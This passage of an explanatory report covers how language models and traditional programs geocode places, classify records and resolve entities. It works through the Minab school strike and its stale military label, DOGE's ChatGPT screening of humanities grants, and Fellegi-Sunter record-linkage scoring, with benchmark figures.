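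Another way is retrieval, which means fetching relevant records and putting them in the model's prompt. In *RACCOON*, Lin, Joshi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini read a news article and name the country of each toponym. A search engine then found similar names in GeoNames, and the program sorted them by population and kept the top 20. GPT-4o mini received these candidates along with the article and chose the coordinates. The researchers compared this with simpler methods on three collections of news articles. These are the percentages of answers within 161 km:

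| Method | GeoVirus | GeoWebNews | LGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazetteer without a language model | 69.7 | 72.1 | 63.3 |
| Language model without a gazetteer | 79.2 | 87.1 | 90.1 |
| RACCOON with one candidate | 80.8 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| RACCOON with 20 candidates | 86.1 | 90.3 | 84.9 |

Giving the model 20 candidates instead of one improved accuracy by about five points on each collection. The single candidate was usually the most populous match, so this gain is a rough estimate of how much it helps the model to be able to reject that match.

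The language model's higher score than RACCOON's on LGL, a collection with many small American places, is misleading because the two were scored on different sets of toponyms. The model had to find the toponyms itself, and the researchers scored it only on the 2,964 that it wrote exactly as in the reference answers. RACCOON received the toponyms in advance and returned answers for 4,439. If missing answers count as wrong, the model located about 60% of LGL's toponyms and RACCOON about 84%. This second comparison favors RACCOON, however, because it didn't have to find any names.

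RACCOON is biased toward populous places. It sorts candidates by population before comparing them with the article, so a small place with a common word like "North" in its name may not make the top 20. The model can then give a completely wrong answer even if the article makes the location clear. Results on LGL improved when Lin and colleagues removed the sorting. Accuracy was also lower for the most populous places, but probably only because two databases can reasonably put the center of a large area at different points.

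A lookup can make a good model less accurate. Mioduski gave models descriptions of land grants in Virginia from around 1700, with landmarks such as swamps and neighbors' fields. GPT-4.1 had an average error of 28.5 km without any tools and 37.2 km when it could use Google's geocoder. The geocoder relies on modern names, and the model sometimes averaged a wrong location it returned with others. For one grant, though, the error was 1.5 km with the tool, compared with 9 km for a stronger model without it. The study covered only 43 grants, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but it does show that an exact match in a database can be worse evidence than a model's approximate knowledge of the region.

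The best method also depends on how exact the answer has to be. *Towards efficient and accessible geoparsing of UK local media* found that models trained for the task were better at exact coordinates, while models given only instructions did well enough for broader areas. Horde-Vo and colleagues found a similar difference when they used small language models to match place names with descriptions of places. Searching step by step, from continent to country to province to city, raised one model's share of correct countries on the LGL dataset from 53% to 87%, but the share of places it located within 161 km of the correct point rose only from 39% to 45%.

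### Places that no gazetteer lists

Some places are not in any gazetteer. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026), Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues looked for such places in 13,746 descriptions of where botanists had collected plants in New Zealand. They found no match for 520 names in three gazetteers. When they checked 50 of these by hand, 30 were truly missing, and the rest were misspellings, abbreviations and similar problems. This suggests that about 2% of the descriptions use an unlisted name. Examples include a farm station, the Cave Rock Tearooms and a road junction called Cabstand. New Zealand is well mapped, so the share is probably higher in many other countries.

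The researchers worked out where such places are from the plants. If a botanist found a plant "1 km east of Cabstand" and recorded its coordinates, Cabstand should be about 1 km west of that point. Each description gives every possible location a penalty:

- for "near", the distance from the plant in km ÷ 14
- for a direction, (degrees off)² ÷ (2 × 47²)
- for a stated distance, (km off)² ÷ (2 × 4²)

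The method adds the penalties from all the descriptions and chooses the location with the lowest total. For example, a location 7 km from a plant that grew "near" the place gets a penalty of 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5. A location in the right direction but 5 km away instead of the stated 1 km gets the same penalty, (5 − 1)² ÷ 32 = 0.5. The constants, such as 14 and 32, come from other places with known coordinates and reflect how loosely people use these words. Half the stated directions were off by more than about 47 degrees.

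To test the penalty method, Fernando and colleagues hid the coordinates of 365 known places, each of which appeared in at least three descriptions. They also gave the descriptions to GPT-5.1, but replaced each place's name with "Kolombo" so that the model couldn't use a memorized location. On the usual measure, the two methods were equally accurate: both put 99.5% of the places within 161 km of their true locations. But the penalty method put 36% within 1 km, compared with 28% to 31% for GPT-5.1, depending on the prompt.

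GPT-5.1's median error was still only about 1.8 km without seeing the real names. The plants' coordinates made the task much easier than locating a place in a news story, but the result shows that a model can locate a place well from the evidence around its name. A program that replaces an unlisted name with the most similar one in the gazetteer discards that evidence.

### Which places benefit from better geocoding

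Cafferata and colleagues tested whether language models make geocoding fairer as well as more accurate. They built an agent that reads a report, searches GeoNames as often as it needs to, and chooses an entry. They compared it with the rule-based program on 969 toponyms from 47 humanitarian documents. The agent located 82% of the places to within 161 km, and the older program located 71%. These are the error rates by region and by the income level of the country:

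| Location of the place | Rule-based program | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34% | 25% |
| Asia | 43% | 24% |
| Americas | 44% | 6% |
| Europe | 58% | 0% |
| Low-income countries | 30% | 25% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 44% | 21% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 42% | 23% |
| High-income countries | 65% | 7% |

The agent made fewer errors than the older program everywhere, but low-income countries improved by only 5 points, while high-income countries improved by 58. Low-income countries went from having the fewest errors with the older program to having the most with the agent. The gap between the best and worst continents barely changed, from 24 points to 25, but the worst was now Africa instead of Europe.

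The reversal is weak evidence because fewer than 2% of the places in the full set of documents were in Europe. The sample of 969 therefore probably included fewer than 20 European places, and a few mistakes could change the European figures a lot. The small improvement in low-income countries is more concerning.

The remaining gap seems to come mostly from the agent's trouble choosing the right gazetteer entry or from the gazetteer itself, since GPT-5 missed only 1% to 2% of the toponyms on each continent. An older recognizer missed 28% in Asia and 6% in Europe. Cafferata and colleagues note that an agent that relies on GeoNames inherits its gaps.

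Without a gazetteer, models are also much more accurate in some regions than in others. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) gave 14 models the coordinates of a city and asked them to name it, counting a neighboring city as wrong. The models got the country right 59% to 97% of the time, but the city only 1% to 23%. On average, they named the right city for 14.7% of the coordinates in North America, 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. In another task, a model identified "Rye" as the English town when the question was about Rye in Australia.

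Larger models know more geography. On the eight tasks that needed such knowledge, the largest Qwen3 model scored 11 points higher than the smallest. But a model can improve everywhere and still lag in the same places, so this doesn't show that the regional gap is closing. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) found that models were also worse at reconstructing people's routes in Africa, the Middle East, South America, South Asia and Oceania than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia. GPT-4.1 was an exception in South Asia, where most of the routes it reconstructed well were hiking trails in Bhutan.

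Errors also occur in well-documented places. Horde-Vo and colleagues mapped the errors of one of their better systems and found clusters in western China and in parts of the United States, where it got the country right less than half the time. They suggest that this is partly because many American towns have European names. A more complete gazetteer would help with places missing from current ones, but it would also add more places that share a name, which a program can tell apart only by using the rest of the text.

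## Stored labels used in place of inspection: a school in Minab and the humanities grants

A military planner can have a building's exact coordinates and still be wrong about what it is. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A US defense database still listed the school as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The missiles seem to have hit the building the planners had chosen, so the strike was probably not the result of a geocoding error.

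No language model is known to have classified the school as a military site. But ChatGPT did produce the labels for humanities grants a year earlier, when US government staff asked it to classify them from short descriptions. In both cases, people relied on a label when better evidence was available.

### What is known about the strike

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawk cruise missiles. Munitions experts who examined pictures of missile fragments thought the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. According to several news outlets, a preliminary US military inquiry also found that American forces were probably responsible.

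The US government has not accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had done it. The head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

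Published death tolls differ, mostly because some date from the first weeks:

| Who gave the figure | When | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) | March | at least 175 |
| Just Security | March | at least 165 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | April | 156 |
| UN fact-finding mission, as reported by EconoTimes | September | 157 |
| Airwars (2026) | October | at least 157 |

Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified all 157 by name and counted 123 children among them, none older than 13. The prosecutor had lowered an earlier Iranian figure of 168 after detailed investigations, and the new total included 120 students, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Iranian media reports of 168 deaths were still circulating in September. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives 178, but that covers two separate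 strikes. The best-supported figures therefore differ by only one or two deaths. Sources also disagree on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

### How the label outlived the base

The military label was once correct. According to Just Security, the building was part of the IRGC compound until some time between 2013 and 2016. Someone then fenced it off from the compound, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation from September that found this work was finished by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

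The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with intelligence on possible targets, still labeled the building as part of the base in 2026. Central Command officers reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

Bloomberg reported in June, citing people familiar with the inquiry, that one analyst had noticed the change and recorded remarks about the site in 2019. The remarks went into a digital tool that was not connected to the main database for developing targets, so they never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years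 behind schedule.

The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images. If so, the age of the images can't fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would have been taken after the fence, the paint and the playground appeared. Someone still had to look at the image to check whether the label was right.

The chance that a stored label is wrong grows with its age. If a fixed share of buildings changes use each year and nobody updates the records, then

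share of labels still correct = (1 − yearly rate of change)^years

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 500 military buildings becomes civilian each year. After ten years, about 98% of the labels (0.998¹⁰) would still be correct, but a list of 1,000 such buildings would contain about 20 civilian ones. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Their labels were surely not all ten years old, so this example doesn't estimate how many were wrong. It shows why a database that is reliable for most purposes can still be unsafe as the only basis for a strike.

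Visible evidence can outweigh even a label that is 98% reliable. Suppose that playground markings are visible at half of the 20 converted buildings, but at only one in 1,000 of those still in military use. Of the 1,000 buildings, about 10 civilian ones and one military one would have such markings, so a building with a military label and a playground would have a 10 in 11 chance of being civilian. Much lower odds should be enough for a planner to stop and ask for more information, because the harm from a wrong strike is so great.

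Repeating a label does not make it more reliable. A target list, a briefing and a legal review may all describe a building as an IRGC facility, but if they all took the description from the same database, they amount to one piece of evidence. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who reviewed the target using the agency's outdated classification would not have found the mistake.

### The role of Maven

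The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that helps the US military analyze intelligence and choose targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also suggested which unit should attack a target, and how.

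Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with other candidates, still cataloged as an IRGC facility, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The officials also said that some people at Central Command relied on it too much. Some users expected Maven to point out old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why.

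Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. None of this contradicts the officials' account, because the software could have worked as designed, passing on the label it received, while its users believed it had also checked the label. The more important question about fault is whether Palantir or the military encouraged that belief, and none of the published accounts answers it.

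Sources disagree about what part, if any, a language model played. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that, contrary to the first reports, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. Officials quoted in March, before Bloomberg's reports about reliance on Maven, thought it unlikely that an AI targeting system had caused the error. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

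Even if a language model did help to rank the targets, it didn't invent the classification, which dates from when the building was part of the base, at least six years before Anthropic released Claude. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that an old label entered a fast process and the people using that process didn't check it. Just Security says such software may have "laundered" the mistake into the strike plan by making it look like the result of analysis.

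Torpey also mentions an incident that is closer to an error by a model. A US special operations analyst reportedly used a chatbot that made up a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components bound for Iran. In Minab, the false description came from a government database.

### Who could have checked

According to Just Security, US military doctrine requires officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources before they approve a target, so they are not supposed to rely on an inherited label. An optional process called target vetting tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether it used this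 process.

Fewer people were available to look for civilians than in earlier years. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a 2022 Pentagon program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said staff working on civilian harm fell by about 90% across the Defense Department, to fewer than 20 people, and from ten people to one at Central Command. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Current and former officials told Allam the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. We can't know whether it would have saved this school, but it was meant to do work such as looking for schools near a target.

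The officials also said that the pace of the campaign left less time to confirm targets, but that is only a partial explanation. If a basic comparison with recent images and public maps took ten minutes per target, a team of 20 could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. A proper review takes longer, but a naval base doesn't move, so analysts could have done most of this work before the war, at any time in the nine or more years since the school got its own entrances.

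Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the project that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was already hard to find people for the work. Maven's users expected the software to find errors, while Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which kept the data, pointed to its analysts' thorough work, and one of those analysts had in fact found the problem.

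Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian, and to presume, if there is doubt, that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but according to Just Security, the duty to verify is widely accepted as binding on all countries. The presumption only helps when there is doubt, and in this case the database gave one category for the building while the analyst's doubt was stored somewhere else.

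In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. Six months earlier, Just Security had thought a war crimes prosecution unlikely under the rules of the International Criminal Court, which generally require intent and knowledge. It had considered a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic. The two assessments apply different standards, and "reasonable grounds" is less demanding than proof at a trial. Both conclude that the planners should have done more to check.

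### Changes to the checks on targets

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and planned targets go through a stricter review before a strike.

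These changes address the mistake directly, since the school's website and map entry could now raise an alert. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. But no published figures show how many errors they find or miss, so it is too early to say how well they work.

Maven still can't correct the official database. If it detects that a building has become a school, somebody has to change the record, or the next person who uses the database will find the old label. Public sources also have gaps. A building marked as a school on Google Maps is probably a school, but a building with no entry could be anything, especially in a country where many small institutions have no website. An automated check that treats "no contradiction found" as confirmation would give users another reason to trust a label that may be wrong.

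### Sorting humanities grants with ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that funds museums, archives, documentaries and historical research. In the spring of 2025 it canceled more than 1,400 grants. According to press accounts of the lawsuits that followed, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had used ChatGPT to help decide which grants to end. They gave it short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). They told it to begin each answer with "yes" or "no" and to use fewer than 120 characters.

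The prompt didn't define DEI, which can refer to hiring preferences, staff training, research on a minority's history, or simply letting more people use an archive. That left the interpretation to ChatGPT, and the prompt's words "at all" favored the broadest one.

One of the flagged grants was for a museum's heating and ventilation system. ChatGPT reportedly reasoned that the new equipment would help preserve the collection, which would help give diverse audiences more access to it. Each step has some logic, but the same argument would apply to a new roof or a larger parking lot at any museum open to the public, so a reader learns very little from it about this particular grant.

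A vague question can produce many wrong labels even if the model answers it correctly. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 10 promote DEI under a strict definition and another 50 have some connection to diversity, access or inclusion. A model that correctly identifies everything that relates "at all" to DEI will flag all 60. Anyone who reads its answers as a list of projects that promote DEI will be wrong about 50 of them. A better model wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the question.

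The required format probably made the answers worse. A language model writes from left to right, so if it must start with "yes" or "no", the explanation can only justify an answer already written, unless the model first reasoned in hidden text. A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about 20 words, enough to give one reason for a label but hardly enough to weigh it against another. The prompt also gave the model no option to answer that the description was too short to tell.

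The descriptions were also written to give the public a rough idea of each project, not to settle whether it met a political criterion years later. A phrase such as "diverse audiences" may be central to a project or just a polite addition. The full application would usually show which, because it includes the work plan and the budget. The museum's application would show how much of the money was for heating equipment.

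The government presented the cancellations as a matter of policy, and the endowment wrote to grantees that it was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. Government lawyers argued that disputes over canceled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money against the government. In July 2025, the federal judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to members of the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, because she found that they were likely to show that the government had violated their right to free speech.

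An administration can change what it funds, within the law, but if it says it is ending a grant because of the project's subject, it has to classify that subject correctly. ChatGPT classified the project descriptions, but people compiled the final lists, so some flagged projects may have lost their money for other reasons.

### An old label and a new one

The two cases call for different checks, because the labels went wrong in different ways.

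| | Minab school | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | A defense database | ChatGPT's answer to a short prompt |
| Age of the label | About ten years out of date | New |
| Better evidence | Satellite images, the school's website, public maps, an analyst's note | Full applications, the grantees themselves |
| Who could have checked | Intelligence analysts, Central Command officers, civilian-harm staff | DOGE staff, the endowment's own experts |

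A date next to the military label in Minab would have shown planners that nobody had confirmed the building's use for ten years, which would have given them a reason to look again. ChatGPT had produced the grant labels only recently, so reviewers there needed the definition behind each "yes" and the passage that supported it, rather than a date. For the heating system, they would have found little more than a sentence about audiences.

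Checking was also much easier for the grants. The endowment had the applications in its own files, employed people who knew the projects, and could have taken another month to review them without putting lives at risk. In Minab, some of the evidence was in a separate intelligence tool and the planners were working quickly, though the satellite images and the map entry were available to anyone. A court can order the government to restore a grant, although by then a museum may have dropped the project or a researcher may have taken another job. A missile strike can't be undone, so planners need to inspect a target afresh even when its military label is very probably right.

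## Deciding whether two records describe the same person or company

A clinic may have one record for Katherine Meyer, born on May 4, 1981, and another for Kate Maier, born on April 5, 1981. These could be two patients, or someone could have misspelled one patient's name and swapped the day and month of her birth. Entity resolution is the task of working out which records describe the same entity. A clinic that merges the records of two patients may give one of them the other's test results. If it fails to merge two records of one patient, a doctor may overlook an allergy.

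Programs usually do this in three stages. They first choose which pairs of records to compare (blocking), then decide whether the two records in each pair describe the same entity (matching), and finally combine the matched pairs into groups (clustering). Each group should hold all the records of one person or company.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

One million records form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare in detail. Blocking keeps only pairs that have something in common, such as a date of birth or a similar surname.

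If blocking leaves out a pair of records, the later stages never compare them. A program that compares only records with the same surname can't detect that Anna Novak and Anna Fischer are the same woman before and after her marriage, however good its matching model is. Developers therefore combine several blocking rules, so that the program also compares records that share, for example, a phone number.

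Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Entity Resolution in Practice* how hard it is to find the last few matching pairs. Their system, built at the retailer Walmart, turns each record into a list of numbers and retrieves the records with the most similar lists. In a test on music records, one such search missed 67 true pairs, or 2.3%. Combining several searches with different settings recovered only 11 of them. Having the matching model accept weaker matches would not have recovered the other 56, because the searches never passed them to it.

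### Scoring how alike two names are

Fuzzy matching scores how similar two strings of text are, so that a misspelling doesn't rule out a match. The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Changing "Meyer" into "Maier" takes two substitutions, e to a and y to i, so the distance is 2. To compare names of different lengths, programs often convert it into a score:

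similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer name

Meyer and Maier differ by two substitutions in five letters, so they score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Meyer and Beyer differ by only one and score 0.8, although Maier is a spelling variant of Meyer and Beyer is a different name.

Jaro-Winkler similarity, which statisticians developed for matching census records, is more forgiving of letters in the wrong order. It starts from

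Jaro = ⅓ × (shared ÷ length of name 1 + shared ÷ length of name 2 + (shared − swaps) ÷ shared)

Here "shared" is the number of letters that both names have in roughly the same position, and "swaps" is half the number of shared letters that are out of order. The full measure then adds a bonus for names that begin alike:

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × identical letters at the start (at most 4) × (1 − Jaro)

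"Martha" and the typing error "Marhta" contain the same six letters with one adjacent pair swapped, so their Jaro score is ⅓ × (1 + 1 + 5/6) = 0.944. The first three letters are identical, which raises the score to 0.961. Edit distance gives this pair only 0.67 because it counts the swap as two substitutions.

Jaro-Winkler ranks Beyer (0.87) above Maier (0.76) as a match for Meyer because it compares letters, not sounds. According to Yancey's *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage* (2005), the US Census Bureau uses a version that gives partial credit for letters people tend to confuse, such as a and e.

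A cut-off score that works well for one community can also produce many more false matches in another. Yancey paired surnames from the 2000 census at random and counted how many pairs scored above 0.889. In most groups of surnames, about 0.04% of pairs did, but in three groups that consisted mostly of Hispanic surnames, about 0.6% did. Yancey thought that more of the random pairs in those three groups were identical by coincidence.

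Company names contain words that do little to identify the company. OpenSanctions, which maintains a public database of people and companies under sanctions, gives the example of Sparkles Business Corporation and Sporks Business Corporation in *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025). The names are nearly 30 characters long and differ by only three edits, so they score 89% for similarity. OpenSanctions' newer matching program treats "Business Corporation" as generic and mainly compares Sparkles with Sporks, which score 50%.

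### Adding up the evidence from each field

A name score still has to be combined with the date of birth, the address and whatever else the records contain. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who proved that the best way to link records is a test based on likelihood ratios, as *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) recounts. It uses two probabilities for each field:

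- m, the chance that the field agrees if both records describe the same person
- u, the chance that it agrees if they describe different people

Errors and changes of name or address keep m below 1, and coincidence keeps u above 0. The weights are

weight if the field agrees = log₂(m ÷ u)

weight if it disagrees = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

These are the likelihood ratios from Bayes' rule, written as logarithms so that a program can add them instead of multiplying. Each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

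Suppose m is 0.95 for surnames. If a surname is so rare that u is 0.0001, agreement adds log₂(9,500), or about 13.2. If one person in 100 has the surname, making it slightly more common than Smith in the United States, u is 0.01 and agreement adds about 6.6.

Conflicting dates of birth lower the total. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's free record-linkage software, suggests that dates of birth agree in about 98% of record pairs for the same person (m ≈ 0.98) and in about 1 in 10,000 pairs for different people. A conflict therefore adds log₂(0.02 ÷ 0.9999), or about −5.6, to the total, which falls to 7.6 for the rare surname and 0.9 for the common one.

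Both totals are still positive, but they leave out the base rate. If a program compares a record with 100,000 others, exactly one of which is a true match, the prior odds for each pair are 1 to 99,999. That is a starting weight of −16.6. The chance of a match is then 2^total ÷ (1 + 2^total):

| Surname (agrees) | Date of birth | Weight of the two fields | Total with starting weight | Chance of a match |
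|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Agrees | 26.5 | 9.9 | 99.9% |
| Common | Agrees | 19.8 | 3.2 | 90% |
| Rare | Conflicts | 7.6 | −9.0 | 0.2% |
| Common | Conflicts | 0.9 | −15.7 | 0.002% |

Even a rare surname is far from enough by itself here. If neither record had a date of birth, the total would be 13.2 − 16.6 = −3.4, which means a chance of about 9% that the two records describe the same person.

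A conflict counts for less if the data are poor. If only half of true matches agree on the date of birth because clerks often guessed it, a conflict subtracts 1 point instead of 5.6. Like the CFPB's method, this one assumes that its clues are independent, so it overstates the case for merging the records of a father and son who share both a rare surname and an address.

The Census Bureau gave identical names the full agreement weight. For names that nearly agreed, it reduced the weight linearly as the Jaro-Winkler score fell, reaching the full disagreement weight at a score of about 0.78.

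Fellegi and Sunter also allowed for abstention. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that they set two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person reviews the rest. For given error rates, this rule sends as few pairs as possible to the reviewer.

### Rules and language models on sanctions data

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 pairs of records, each labeled by whether both records describe the same entity. The records come from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, including sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians. OpenSanctions' analysts had labeled most of the pairs while maintaining its database.

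The researchers compared language models with OpenSanctions' older rule-based matcher, which combines 18 measures of how well names, dates and identifiers agree. The language models received instructions but no worked examples. The researchers scored both approaches by F1, the combined measure also used for named-entity recognition. The last two columns below show the researchers' error counts converted into rates.

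| Method | F1 | Different entities wrongly matched | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "match" | 87.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3 | 62% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5 | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 4% | 0.9% |

Always answering "match" scores 87.0 because 76.9% of the pairs do match. The rules scored 91.3, only 4.3 points higher, and wrongly matched most of the pairs that analysts had judged to be different. OpenSanctions had set a low threshold because it preferred false matches, which analysts could reject, to missing real ones.

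One of these pairs is two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers, different fathers and addresses in different cities. The rules gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum, because the name, country and source matched. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, agreement on a common name should have added little to the score, and the conflicting ID numbers should have lowered it a lot.

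Language models made other kinds of mistakes. They often missed matches between names in different scripts, and they treated small data-entry errors, such as a date off by one day, as proof that two records described different people. The instructions probably contributed to the second problem, because Smith and colleagues told the models to look for conflicts and answer "same" unless they found one.

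Treating two records as a match unless they conflict suits a dataset in which three-quarters of the pairs match. It would work badly in sanctions screening, where nearly all alerts concern someone other than the sanctioned party, because records with only a name in common don't conflict and would be treated as a match.

A third of the pairs (33.6%) also inflate every score. When an analyst merges two records of a politician, the database automatically merges the attached records of the offices that politician held, so all 254,242 pairs of this kind are matches. Judging by Smith and colleagues' error counts, the inflation helps weak methods more, although they describe it as uniform. On the analysts' own pairs, always answering "match" would score about 79 and the rules about 86, while GPT-4o would still score at least 98. The best language model's advantage is therefore larger than the headline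 figures suggest.

The benchmark can't show how many true matches the whole process finds, because it contains only pairs that passed blocking. If two records of one person had no similar names, shared identifiers or other indexed features in common, no analyst saw them together. The rules are also no longer OpenSanctions' newest, and the models may have seen some of these public records in training.

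In *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), OpenSanctions describes how it now gives each uncertain pair of records to two language models. One acts as an analyst and the other as a senior reviewer looking for reasons to distrust the proposed decision. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, two Austrian records each described a deputy member of a municipal council, one in Schlins and the other in Schruns. These are different villages, and the model kept the records apart, although the older kind of scoring had given them a match score of 0.97. Models also make odd mistakes. Some treated a defense minister and a later prime minister as probably different people because the jobs are so different.

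### Names in different scripts

Edit distance can't match "Karim" with "كريم" because the two strings share no letters. Programs can convert one script into the other first, but this loses information. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) notes that Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowels unwritten, so people converting a name have to supply them, and they do so differently. OpenSanctions' newer matcher therefore also looks names up in a table of 1.16 million spellings, which connects Abdul Karim with Abdelkarim, the Turkish Abdülkerim and versions in several other scripts.

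Blocking also has to work across scripts. *Symphonym* (2026) puts similar-sounding names from 36 writing systems close together. In a test on medieval Hebrew and Arabic place names, its first suggestion was right 89.3% of the time.

Only 3.8% of the pairs in OpenSanctions Pairs have a Latin name on one side and a non-Latin name on the other, so a model could fail on all of them and still get a high overall score. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested directly how script affects matching. They collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a usual name and a birth name or pseudonym, and showed them to models in either Latin letters or Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than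 98% of pairs of different people in both scripts.

Much of this failure came from the model's threshold for answering "yes". Its internal score for "yes" was usually higher for true pairs than for false ones, but rarely high enough to produce that answer. Gopal and colleagues added a fixed number, chosen on separate data, to the score. On the Devanagari test pairs, this raised the share of true pairs accepted from 5.8% to 80.8%, and false acceptances from 0.8% to 5.0%. So a model that confidently answers "different" may still have the information to answer correctly. The bias varies between models. Gemma 2 2B accepted nearly all the true pairs, but also about three quarters of the false ones.

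The pairs were easier to classify than they look, since a simple classifier using five measures of text similarity did better on them than the corrected model. The classifier did much worse once the researchers chose false pairs with more similar names. Automatic conversion to Latin letters didn't reliably help Qwen. The conversion produced the spelling people use for fewer than 5% of the names, which suggests that a model needs a familiar spelling as well as a familiar alphabet.

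Better evidence can make the script matter much less. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether pairs of names from the medieval Mongol world referred to the same person, first from the names alone and then with short descriptions based on historical sources. On the same 108 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 99.1%. With only the names, it had abstained on nearly all the pairs, which the researchers counted as wrong, though abstaining was often sensible.

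Five of the pairs were different people with identical names, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. The five models got none of the 25 answers right from the names alone. With the descriptions, they got 24 right and abstained once.

The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, got 94.4% right from the descriptions alone but 88.0% when it also had the names. All 13 of its errors with names were false merges, and it had judged ten of those pairs correctly without the names. The overall drop could be due to chance, but BERT also answered some questions about people's native languages better without their names.

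### How one bad link can merge many records

Programs usually form clusters by following the links between records. If record A matches B and B matches C, the program puts all three together without comparing A with C. This saves comparisons and is correct if every link is correct.

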